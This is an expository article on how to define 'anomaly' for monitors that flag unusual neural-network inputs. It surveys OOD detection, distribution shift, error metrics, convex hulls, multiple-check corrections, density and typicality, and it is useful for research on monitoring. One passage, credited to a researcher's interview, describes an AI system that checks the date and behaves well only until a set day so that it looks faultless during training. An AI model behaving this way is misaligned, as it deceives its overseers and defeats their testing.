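# Defining "anomaly" for monitors of neural network inputs: neither too weak nor too strong

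## What a monitor must flag, and the two ways a definition can fail

An anomaly detector for a neural network is a program that checks each input as it arrives and flags any that is unlike the data used to build and test the network. Networks need such a monitor because they return an output for any input of the right format. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) give the example of a classifier trained to recognise certain skin lesions. If a clinic gives it a picture of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, it still names one of the lesions it was trained to recognise. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) complained in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems tend to fail without an error message, whereas most software gives one when it receives the wrong kind of input.

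The response to a flag depends on the system. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list calling a human operator, switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance, and retraining the network. Each response has a drawback, so the definition of "unlike" matters a good deal. Researchers were slow to provide one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, looked for a formal definition of out-of-distribution data, found none even in the founding papers, and wrote their own.

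### From reference data to a flag

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, described the ordinary form of the method in a July 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, using the example of a factory that makes widgets. Nobody has a full list of the ways a widget can be bad, but the average widget is good. So the factory measures several things about each widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

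The widgets that set the average are the *reference data*, and the distribution they come from is the *reference distribution*. The number of deviant measurements is the *anomaly score*, and two is the *threshold*. A monitor for a neural network has the same parts. Zhang and colleagues write it as a function that flags an input *x* if S(*x*) ≥ λ, where S is the score and λ the threshold. An early and still common score uses the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class, and a low probability counts as suspicious. Other scores measure how far the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing the input, are from those that the training data produced.

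The reference data can also supply the threshold. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge et al., 2024) converts each score into a p-value, the share of reference inputs with a score at least as extreme. If 30 of 10,000 reference inputs score at least as extreme as the new one, its p-value is 0.003. A monitor that flags everything below 0.01 will flag about 1% of inputs from the reference distribution. The calculation doesn't guarantee any flag rate for inputs from other distributions.

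The choice of reference data depends partly on the monitor's purpose. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "not-hotdog detector", for which hotdogs, French or American, are normal and steaks, rice and cats are anomalies. A pencil sketch of a hotdog is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the input looks different but the right label stays the same. The steak is an example of *semantic shift*, because its right label is not among the known classes. Most research on out-of-distribution detection aims to detect semantic shift and to have the network handle inputs like the sketch. Yang and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want the system to reject inputs that deviate from the training data in any way.

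### One odd input, or a changed stream

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the task of deciding whether a single input came from some distribution other than the reference distribution. *Distribution shift* is a property of a whole stream of inputs: a difference between the reference distribution and the distribution of current inputs. An OOD input can occur without distribution shift, and vice versa.

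A stream of inputs can shift without containing any odd input. Rabanser and colleagues created such shifts by removing some or all of the images of one class from standard image collections, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. Removing every zero from MNIST changes the stream, but each remaining image is still an ordinary digit. Their method compares a batch of new inputs with a batch of reference inputs, and they say it cannot decide whether any given sample is in or out of distribution.

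The opposite case is one bizarre input in a normal stream. Dadalto and colleagues detect shift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of scores in a window of inputs and that of the reference scores. Replacing one input in a window of 1,000 can change that gap by at most 0.001, however strange the new input is. Monitors that accumulate evidence over time can also miss a single strange input. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents one designed for lasting drift, notes that a brief deviation may trigger a late alarm or none, and recommends running a faster detector alongside it.

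A deployed system usually needs both kinds of monitoring. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse full of robots with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. The word "anomaly", though, applies to a single input, and a definition of it has to separate the inputs worth flagging from the rest.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that a monitor has processed 1,100 inputs, and that someone has since established which of them mattered. The numbers are invented.

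| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Inputs that matter | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The *false alarm rate* is the share of ordinary inputs that the monitor flags, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The *detection rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of the inputs that matter that it flags, here 80%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 16, a measure of the *informativeness* of an alarm: how much the alarm raises the odds that the input is of the kind that matters. (How high the odds end up depends also on the base rate, that is, on how common such inputs are to begin with.)

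Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and report the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% means the score is no better than chance.

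A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still perform badly, because in use it runs at a single threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a detector called ODIN on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its AUROC against photographs of house numbers was 89.9%, but with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3% of images from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. The miss rate therefore depends on the kind of anomaly, which the engineer does not know when setting the threshold.

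The term "false positive" can mislead readers of the OOD literature. In medicine and most of machine learning, "positive" means that the thing sought is present, so a false positive is a false alarm. Many OOD papers instead call the *normal* inputs positive, so a false positive is a missed anomaly. This changes the meaning of the usual summary figure, FPR@95, which is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. With normal inputs as positive, the table above has a true positive rate of 95% (950 of 1,000) and a false positive rate of 20% (20 missed anomalies out of 100), so its FPR@95 is 20%. With anomalies as positive, computing FPR@95 requires lowering the threshold until the monitor catches 95 of the 100 anomalies, then counting the false alarms at that threshold, which the table does not show.

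Careful papers show the same confusion. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, counted normal inputs as positive, but its successor by Zhang and colleagues counts anomalies as positive. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR@95 as the share of OOD samples that are classified as normal and, in the same passage, treats it as a guide to false alarms. The terms "false alarm rate" and "detection rate" avoid this confusion because they mean the same thing under both conventions.

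### Too weak and too strong

A language model is trained only on text from before 2024. On January 1 of that year, it receives its first message dated 2024. Is that message an anomaly?

Xu used nearly this example in the interview with Filan. He wanted to catch an AI system that checks the date and behaves well only until a certain day, so that it would look faultless if training ended before then. A natural rule is to find whatever stayed constant during training and flag any input on which it takes a new value. The rule catches this system, but it also flags the new year's first message, because "the year is before 2024" had always been true, and every dated message after it. Among these messages, the detection rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%, so their ratio is 1 and the operator learns nothing from an alarm. A definition of anomaly is *too weak* when most ordinary inputs satisfy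 it.

Xu thinks it acceptable to flag every new value if the inputs keep coming from one unchanging distribution, since a million clean samples should bring the false alarm rate down to around one in a million. If N + 1 inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that only the last one has a given yes-or-no property is at most 1/(N + 1). But real inputs change over time, so the messages of 2024 do not come from the distribution of 2023. An input also has many properties, and many more combinations of properties, each with its own small chance of being new. As Xu put it, "The world is combinatorially vast, why is not every input this crazy novel thing". He suggested an answer, which he called handwavy: the network abstracts, applying the same forms of reasoning to many different inputs. A network that has learned to add still adds in the same way when it receives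 larger numbers than it has ever seen, so nothing anomalous has happened. On this view, whether an input is anomalous depends on the mechanism the network uses to process it, but Xu admits that he has no precise account of what a mechanism is.

Suppose an engineer tries to reduce the alarms by having the monitor flag only inputs that are not readable text in a language the model knows. The monitor then passes the new year's invoices and emails, but it also passes the question "Who won last month's election?", which the model answers from old text, naming the winner of the previous election. A definition is *too strong* when its condition is so strict that it excludes inputs that matter. The date itself can also cause problems. Filan recalled that Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, quarreled with users who insisted that the year was 2023.

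One definition can have both faults. "Contains a date in 2024" covers thousands of harmless invoices but misses the question about the election, which contains no date. Adjusting a threshold will not help, because the score ranks the invoices above the election question.

The terms "weak" and "strong" are easy to get backwards. They describe the condition an input must meet to count as anomalous, meaning not normal. A narrow definition of normal therefore gives a weak definition of anomaly. For example, if only text from before 2024 is normal, nearly every new input is anomalous. A broad definition of normal, such as any readable text, gives a strong definition of anomaly. An engineer might well call the first monitor "strict" because it lets few inputs through, even though its definition of anomaly is weak.

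### Three tests for a definition

A usable definition must cover the inputs that matter and few ordinary ones, and a monitor must be able to check each input against it on arrival.

"Ordinary" has to mean ordinary in use. A threshold set on reference data keeps false alarms rare among inputs that resemble that data, but it is harder to keep them rare among ordinary inputs that don't. Rabanser and colleagues point out that in practice distributions shift constantly and that the shifts are often benign. A change in the date, for example, is a benign shift that reaches every user on the same day.

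Which inputs matter depends on what the monitor is for, so a definition alone cannot settle it. Hodge and colleagues criticise the use of "out of distribution" as another word for "unsafe", because a system may handle an unfamiliar scene well and may fail inside its intended domain where its training left a gap. Their example of such a gap is a traffic sign that the network did not learn. They ask developers to state the requirement as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector". Before developers can fill in Y, someone must specify which inputs should raise the alarm.

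A monitor must be able to compute the definition when an input arrives, which is difficult or impossible for several definitions. *Outlier detection*, as Yang and colleagues use the term, picks the odd members out of a complete set of observations, but a monitor does not have the inputs that will arrive later. Tests on windows must wait for the window to fill. In the satellite and aerial image experiments of *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), larger windows generally made shifts easier to detect, but the paper warns that slow detectors may be of limited use on a drone that has to react in time. "An input that the network will get wrong" would meet the other two requirements very well, but nobody has the right answer yet when the input arrives. Dietterich (2021) gives the textbook definition in a lecture, where an anomaly is a data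 point generated by a different process from the one that generated the normal data. The monitor receives only the data point and has to infer the process from it.

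## Definitions under which nearly every input is an anomaly

The rule that flagged every message of 2024 failed because the date had changed. Some definitions of anomaly are so weak that they flag almost every input even when all new inputs come from the reference distribution, and every flag is therefore a false alarm.

### No exact match

The simplest definition of novelty counts an input as anomalous if it differs from every reference input. This works fairly well for short messages such as "thanks", which many people type, but longer inputs almost never repeat. If the writer of an email has two equally natural options at each of 100 points, such as "hi" or "hello" at the start, the email has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. Even if the reference data contained a trillion different versions of this email, the chance that the next version was among them would be about 1 in 10^18.

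The problem is worse for images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, stores each image as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If camera noise makes only the last binary digit of each number random, two photographs of the same motionless scene match exactly with probability 2^−3072, or about 10^−925. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that the closest two of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were 701 units apart, a typical difference of about 13 brightness levels per number.

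The definition can also miss inputs that matter. Somebody may well have typed exactly "Who won last month's election?" in 2023. The monitor would then pass the same question in 2024, when the model's answer would be out of date.

### Outside the convex hull

A more forgiving definition accepts any input that lies "between" the reference inputs, meaning inside their *convex hull*. If we treat an input with *d* numbers as a point in *d*-dimensional space, the convex hull of the reference points *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ is the set of all their weighted averages *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A monitor can check whether an input is in the hull when it arrives. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) describes a linear program, a standard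 type of optimisation problem, that has a solution exactly when suitable weights exist.

Treating every input outside the convex hull of the training data as an anomaly has some intuitive appeal. Many researchers call predictions inside the hull *interpolation* and predictions outside it *extrapolation*, and they expect a model to do worse when it extrapolates. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never lands inside the hull, so models in everyday use extrapolate nearly all the time.

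Their theoretical argument starts from a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi. As they state it, if *N* reference points and one new point are drawn uniformly from a *d*-dimensional ball, then as *d* grows, the probability that the new point is in the convex hull of the reference points tends to 1 if *N* > 2^(*d*/2)/*d* and to 0 if *N* < 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. For *d* = 100, the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 1.1 × 10^13 points. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions but only 50,000 training images.

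The statement is wrong, but the error doesn't weaken the argument. The number near 2^(*d*/2) is the threshold for *any one* of *N* random points in a ball to fall inside the hull of the others. There are *N* chances for this, so it happens long before the hull fills the ball. The probability that a new uniform point lands in the hull, by contrast, equals the expected share of the ball's volume that the hull covers. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that this share stays near zero until *N* reaches roughly *d*^(*d*/2), which for *d* = 100 is about 10^100 points, not 10^13.

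A short calculation helps explain the size of this number. Half the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 0.7% of its radius, because 0.993^100 is about one half. Suppose a new point lies at that depth, and a plane passes through it at right angles to the line from the centre. If all the reference points lie on the centre's side of the plane, so does their hull, and the new point is outside it. By a bound that Bonnet and colleagues give for such slices, a random reference point lands beyond the plane with a probability of about 4 in 10^96. Even with ten trillion reference points, almost certainly none of them would land there.

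Other shapes need fewer points, but still far too many. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, cite a threshold of about 2.139^*d* for points spread evenly through a cube, which comes to 10^33 in 100 dimensions. For Gaussian data, Bonnet and colleagues give about e^(*d*/2), or 5 × 10^21. (All these results are limits for large *d*, so the values at 100 are only rough.)

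*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) illustrates the geometry in two dimensions with a drawing of random points on a circle. Each point lies outside the convex hull of the others, unless two coincide. High-dimensional data resemble this drawing because nearly all of the volume is close to the boundary.

### Hulls of real images

Researchers often suppose that natural images, unlike random points in a ball, lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether such a surface would reduce the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull. In simulations with 500,000 trials, they sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through a higher-dimensional space. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bends through. It stopped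 growing only when the data lay in a flat subspace of fixed dimension.

They then counted how many test images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fell inside the hull of the training images. They varied the number of dimensions by either cropping a patch from the centre of each image or shrinking the whole image. The share inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as the number of pixels increased, and became negligible long before the images reached full size.

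A monitor could look at a network's activations instead of the pixels. Balestriero and colleagues passed the images through ResNet18, a network already trained on ImageNet, which turns each one into 512 activations, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. They report the share of test images inside the hull. Subtracting it from 100% gives the false alarm rate of a monitor that flags whatever is outside:

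| Activations used | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 20 | 48% | 79% | 74% |
| 30 | 86% | 100% | 99% |

The MNIST figures for 20 and 30 activations vary a lot with the random choice, but the trend is the same in every column. The definition is usable but rather noisy with 10 activations, and by 30, which is still a small fraction of what the network computes, it flags almost every input.

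Yousefzadeh checked whole images and found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of its training set. Filtering the images with wavelets, which separate coarse patterns from fine detail, did not bring them inside. All the CIFAR-10 test images were also outside in two late layers of a trained network, one with 4,096 activations and the next with 64. A hull monitor on any of these representations would have a false alarm rate of 100%, so a monitor for the CIFAR-10 network would flag ordinary photographs of cats along with X-rays.

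The *distance* to the hull carries more information. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that CIFAR-10 test images lie between 1% and 27% of the hull's diameter away from it. When Yousefzadeh randomly shuffled the pixels of all the images, the distances grew by orders of magnitude. An engineer could therefore use the distance as an anomaly score and set the threshold above the range of normal images. That is a different definition, and its quality depends on what the distance measures. In pixel space, the CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull are mostly white or mostly black, because these are the extreme pixel values. Yousefzadeh also notes that changing the background behind a cat, or moving the cat across the picture, can shift an image a long way in pixel space even though it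 still shows a cat.

Inputs inside the hull aren't always normal either. A photograph of a truck superimposed on one of a frog, each at half strength, is in the hull by definition, though the reference data may contain nothing like it. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the hull, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The altered images look vague, and people would struggle to classify them too. The hull monitor therefore accepts blurred images that the network mostly misclassifies, even though it flags the sharp originals, which the network mostly classifies correctly.

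Hulls can still be useful for data with few dimensions. Barbiero and colleagues studied 109 classification data sets, some with only two features, and concluded that it helps to separate predictions inside the hull from those outside. They expect points outside to be harder to classify in most practical cases, but say a model may do better just outside the hull, close to known points, than inside it where the data are sparse. They also note that when the dimensions outnumber the reference inputs, the hull is flat, like a triangle in a room, and a new point almost surely lies outside it.

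### Unusual in at least one respect

Engineers often build monitors out of many simple checks, such as the length of the message, the share of rare words, or the value of each activation. Suppose each check flags 1 in 1,000 normal inputs, and the monitor flags an input if at least one check does. If the checks are independent, a normal input passes all *k* of them with probability 0.999^*k*, so the monitor flags a share 1 − 0.999^*k* of normal inputs.

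| Number of checks | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Ten thousand checks is a realistic number for a neural network. Even one check for each of the 4,096 activations in the layer that Yousefzadeh examined would flag 98% of normal inputs, if the activations were independent.

In practice the checks are correlated, so the monitor flags fewer inputs than it would if they were independent. Suppose each check flags 0.1% of inputs, and 10,000 checks fall into 100 independent groups whose members always flag the same inputs. The monitor then behaves as if it had 100 checks and flags 9.5% of inputs. Barbiero and colleagues describe the same effect for samples that are close to a given point in *every* feature. The share of such samples shrinks quickly as one adds uncorrelated features, and more slowly if the features are correlated.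 Correlation reduces the effective number of checks, but an engineer who keeps adding different checks will still end up with a monitor that flags most inputs.

The number of checks grows much faster when they cover combinations of features. Suppose texts have 1,000 possible yes-or-no features, such as "mentions a bank" or "contains a table", each present in 1% of texts independently of the others, and the reference set has 100,000 texts. Any two features occur together in 1 text in 10,000, so the reference set should contain each pair about ten times. The chance that it contains no example of a particular pair is e^−10, or about 0.005%. A new text with ten features has 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one of them is missing from the reference set is about 0.2%.

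Suppose the monitor checks triples of features instead. A given triple occurs in one text in a million, so the reference set contains 0.1 examples of it on average, and about 90% of all triples never appear there. The new text has 120 triples. At least one is almost certainly new, so a monitor that flags new triples will flag this text and nearly every other. Each feature added to the combination multiplies the number of reference texts needed by 100, so the engineer would need 10 million texts to cover triples as well as pairs were covered, and a billion for combinations of four.

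### Any difference will do

The fault in all these definitions is that they require only some difference, without specifying which. An exact-match monitor flags an email for one changed word, and a monitor with 10,000 checks flags an input that fails any one of them.

The hull definition has the same form. A point is outside the hull exactly when a flat boundary can separate it from all the reference points, and Yousefzadeh tested images by searching for such a boundary. Each possible direction of the boundary corresponds to checking whether a particular weighted sum of the input's numbers is higher than for every reference input. If a single direction were chosen in advance, a new CIFAR-10 image would have a higher sum than all 50,000 training images with a probability of only 1 in 50,001, barring ties, so false alarms would be very rare. But the hull test allows any direction, chosen after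 the image has arrived, and in 3,072 dimensions some direction always turns out to separate the image from the training set.

### Dividing the error budget

The standard statistical fix is the *Bonferroni correction*. The engineer chooses a false alarm rate for the whole monitor and divides it equally among the checks. With a total rate of 1% and 10,000 checks, each check may flag only one normal input in a million. The monitor's false alarm rate then stays at or below 1% whether or not the checks are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

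The correction makes every check stricter. If a feature follows a Gaussian distribution, 1% of normal inputs deviate from its average by more than 2.6 standard deviations either way, and one in a million deviate by more than 4.9. Suppose something raises one feature of an input by four standard deviations, on top of its ordinary variation. A monitor that checks only this feature, and flags 1% of normal inputs, detects the change 92% of the time. The monitor with 10,000 corrected checks detects it in that feature 19% of the time. For an increase of three standard deviations, the rates are 66% and 3%. The stronger definition of anomaly fixes the false alarm problem, but it makes the monitor miss more moderate deviations.

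The corrected monitor also often misses deviations spread over many features, because it still requires at least one feature to be extreme by itself. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 features each rise by one standard deviation. If the features are independent, the monitor flags such an input only about 6% of the time, because usually no feature exceeds the threshold of 4.9. A score that sums the squared deviations of all the features, with its threshold also set to flag 1% of normal inputs, would catch it almost every time.

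The figure of 4.9 also depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Some quantities produce extreme values much more often than a Gaussian does. In a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, about 1 in 1,000 values lies more than 4.9 standard deviations from the average. With 10,000 independent features like this, the monitor's false alarm rate would return to 99.99% even with the corrected threshold. The right threshold for them is about 9.8 standard deviations. An engineer can avoid assuming a distribution by reading the threshold off the reference data, but 10,000 reference inputs provide very little information about an event that should happen once in a million.

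Sometimes there are too many checks to divide the false alarm rate equally among them. A set of 1,000 features has about 166 million triples, so dividing a total rate of 1% would leave each triple a rate of 6 in 100 billion. The hull allows infinitely many directions, so each direction's share would be zero.

The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose the engineer expects trouble in ten particular features, gives them 0.9 percentage points of the 1% budget and leaves the rest to the other 9,990. The limit for the ten falls to 3.3 standard deviations, and the monitor detects a push of four standard deviations in any of them about 75% of the time. For all the other features, the limit rises to 5.3 and the detection rate drops to 9%. The improvement therefore depends on having a reason to favour certain features before the input arrives, such as a specific failure the engineer has in mind or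 a general preference for simple properties.

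## Low probability and typical sets

An anomaly can be defined as an input with low probability under the reference distribution. A monitor built from thousands of checks has to divide its error budget among them. This definition seems to avoid that problem, because probability condenses everything about an input into a single number.

Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has the same probability, 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. This includes 1,000 heads in a row, which would make most people suspicious. A rule that flags sequences with probability below some threshold therefore flags either all of them or none.

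Low probability becomes more informative if the monitor first sorts the sequences into groups, but how informative it is depends on the groups the engineer chooses, even for the same coin. Suppose the monitor groups sequences by their number of heads. The chance of 400 heads or fewer is about 1 in 7 billion, which is a good reason for an alarm. If the monitor instead groups sequences by their first 20 tosses, there are about a million groups, all equally probable, and none stands out.

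For text, a fixed probability threshold would mostly flag long texts, because a language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. If each word typically has a probability of around one in ten, a 20-word message has a probability of about 10^−20 and a 500-word email about 10^−500.

### Probability density

A continuous measurement has zero probability of taking any exact value, so monitors use *probability density*, which is probability per unit of length (or of area or volume, in more dimensions). The rule is to flag an input *x* if its density *p*(*x*) is below a threshold λ. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) describes an early success of this rule, in which a model trained on four classes detected a fifth. The inputs had only 16 features, and Morningstar and colleagues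 suspect that the success was a coincidence or depended on having so few features.

A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions illustrates a problem that arises in high dimensions. Each sample is a point whose 1,000 coordinates are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of the squared coordinates. Each square averages 1, so the sum is about 1,000 and the distance is about 31.6. This distance varies little between samples, and 99% of them lie between 29.8 and 33.5 from the centre.

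The density at distance *r* from the centre is proportional to e^(−*r*²/2), so it is highest at the centre, at about 10^217 times the density at 31.6. Yet the chance that a sample lands within 15.8 of the centre, half the usual distance, is less than 1 in 10^138, because nearly all the volume is far from the centre, as in the ball of the convex hull argument. Doubling the radius from 15.8 to 31.6 multiplies the volume by 2^1000, or about 10^301, while the density drops by a factor of only 10^163.

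A density threshold with a 1% false alarm rate flags samples farther than 33.3 from the centre. The monitor rates an input at the exact centre as the most normal and passes it, even though practically no samples land there.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) reports a similar reversal with real images. The experiments used *generative models*, which learn the density of a set of training images and can produce new images like them. One of them, Glow, turns an image into Gaussian noise through a series of reversible steps, so the image's density can be computed exactly. Researchers usually call the density that a model assigns to an input its *likelihood*.

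They trained Glow on one collection of images and measured the likelihood it assigned to test images from that collection and from another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training collection | Its own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
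| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The gap of about 1.1 bits per dimension adds up to 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The model therefore assigned house numbers, in geometric mean, 2^3300 times the density it assigned CIFAR-10 photographs. The whole distribution lay towards higher likelihoods, not just a few extreme images, so a monitor that flags low densities would do worse than guessing at detecting house numbers.

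Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder (VAE), showed the same effect. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models changed almost nothing, and stopping training early would not have helped. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, so the effect did not occur in reverse.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by saying the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. For a simplified Glow, which stretches all images by the same factor, they approximated the difference in log-likelihood using the curvature of the log-density near the shared average. This approximation is a sum of three terms, one per colour channel, each of which grows with the difference in variance. None of the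 terms can be negative, whatever the model's parameters, so the approximation predicts that house numbers get the higher likelihood.

The explanation also predicts that an image gains likelihood as its pixels move towards medium grey. Greying the images of both collections did raise their likelihoods. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. Like the centre of the Gaussian, these images have a very high density under the model, but the model does not generate them.

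### The typical set

If both very high and very low densities are unusual, a monitor can flag both. The *typical set*, a concept from Claude Shannon's information theory, contains the inputs for which −log *p*(*x*) is within some tolerance ε of its average value, the entropy *H*:

|−log *p*(*x*) − *H*| ≤ ε

For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, this simplifies to |1,000 − *r*²|/2 ≤ ε. With natural logarithms and ε = 58, the typical set is the shell of points between about 29.7 and 33.4 from the centre. This shell contains about 99% of samples. At the centre, the left side equals 500, so the monitor raises an alarm.

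The textbook definition uses the average of −log *p* over a sequence of *N* independent draws. As *N* grows, the probability that the sequence is in the typical set approaches 1. A single input with many roughly independent coordinates behaves like such a sequence, so the definition works for one point in the Gaussian example. For the fair coin, every sequence is typical, so the monitor never raises an alarm. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which is about 10^119 times as probable as any particular sequence with 750 heads. The typical set still excludes it, because sequences with about 750 heads are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability.

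Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the definition into a test for batches of images. They estimated *H* by averaging −log *p* over the training images. A batch's score is the gap between its own average and this estimate. To set the threshold, they drew many random batches from normal images that the model had not trained on, and took the 99th percentile of the scores. These are the shares of foreign batches that the test flagged when the model was Glow:

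| Trained on | Foreign images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |

The false alarm rate was 1% or 2% throughout. So the test detects the house numbers that a density threshold passes, if it is given enough of them at once. The test suits a monitor for distribution shift better than one that must classify each input as it arrives, because even with two images to average, it missed more than half of the house-number batches.

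Other researchers have measured typicality on single inputs. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a score that uses the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood, that is, how steeply the log-likelihood changes with the input. In the Gaussian example this length equals the distance from the centre, so it is 0 at the centre and about 31.6 for ordinary samples.

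The term "typical set" also has a looser meaning in *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for an interval of usual values for each activation channel of a classifier. The method moves any activation outside its interval to the nearest limit and then computes a classifier-based score. It doesn't flag an input just because an activation leaves its interval.

### What typicality misses

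The typicality test uses only an input's density. In the Gaussian example, a point with one coordinate of 31.6 and 999 coordinates of zero lies at the usual distance from the centre, so it passes the test, although the chance of any coordinate being that large is less than 1 in 10^215. A monitor that checked each coordinate separately would flag the point, even with a Bonferroni correction.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, constructed a similar case in two dimensions. They took samples from a Gaussian and moved each one onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The line looks nothing like the original round cloud, but each point keeps its density under the Gaussian, so both the density rule and the typicality test do no better than chance. They also proved more generally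 that, for any score computed from the reference distribution, there are other distributions that the score cannot distinguish from it.

When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces from CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles, was closer to the training average than the average likelihood of new faces. So no threshold could reliably flag the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the faces. The test's results also depend on the model. With clothing as the reference data, the test flagged 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a different dataset, when it used a PixelCNN, and 100% when it used a VAE.

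It is also unclear why typicality should be judged by density. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, return to the centre of the Gaussian and suggest looking at the average of the coordinates instead of the distance. This average is close to 0 for ordinary samples and exactly 0 at the centre, so the centre now looks typical. Conversely, the point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at the usual distance of 31.6, but its average is about 32 standard deviations above 0.

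Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath raise a further objection, using the coin that favours heads. If the all-heads sequence replaces one sequence with 75% heads in the typical set, the new set has the same size and a slightly higher total probability. Being small and containing almost all the probability is therefore no reason to prefer the original set. Its distinguishing feature is that its members are all about equally probable, and Zhang et al. see no reason why a detector should need this.

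### Wrong models or a wrong definition

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the house-number result to the model and think the low-density definition is sound. No one would expect ever to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, so its true density should be zero. A perfect model would then assign every house number a lower density than every normal image.

They show with some arithmetic how a model could be so wrong about house numbers and yet never generate one. Suppose there are a million normal images, each with a true probability of one in a million, and 10,000 foreign images with a probability of zero. A model moves 1% of the probability from the normal images to the foreign ones, divided equally. Every foreign image now has a higher probability (10^−6) than every normal one (0.99 × 10^−6), but 99% of what the model generates is normal, and its average log-likelihood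 on normal images has dropped only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With fewer foreign images, a smaller error could have the same effect.

A model can also be wrong because its form doesn't fit the data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which a single bell curve is fitted to data that lie on both sides of zero. The curve peaks at zero, where the data are scarce.

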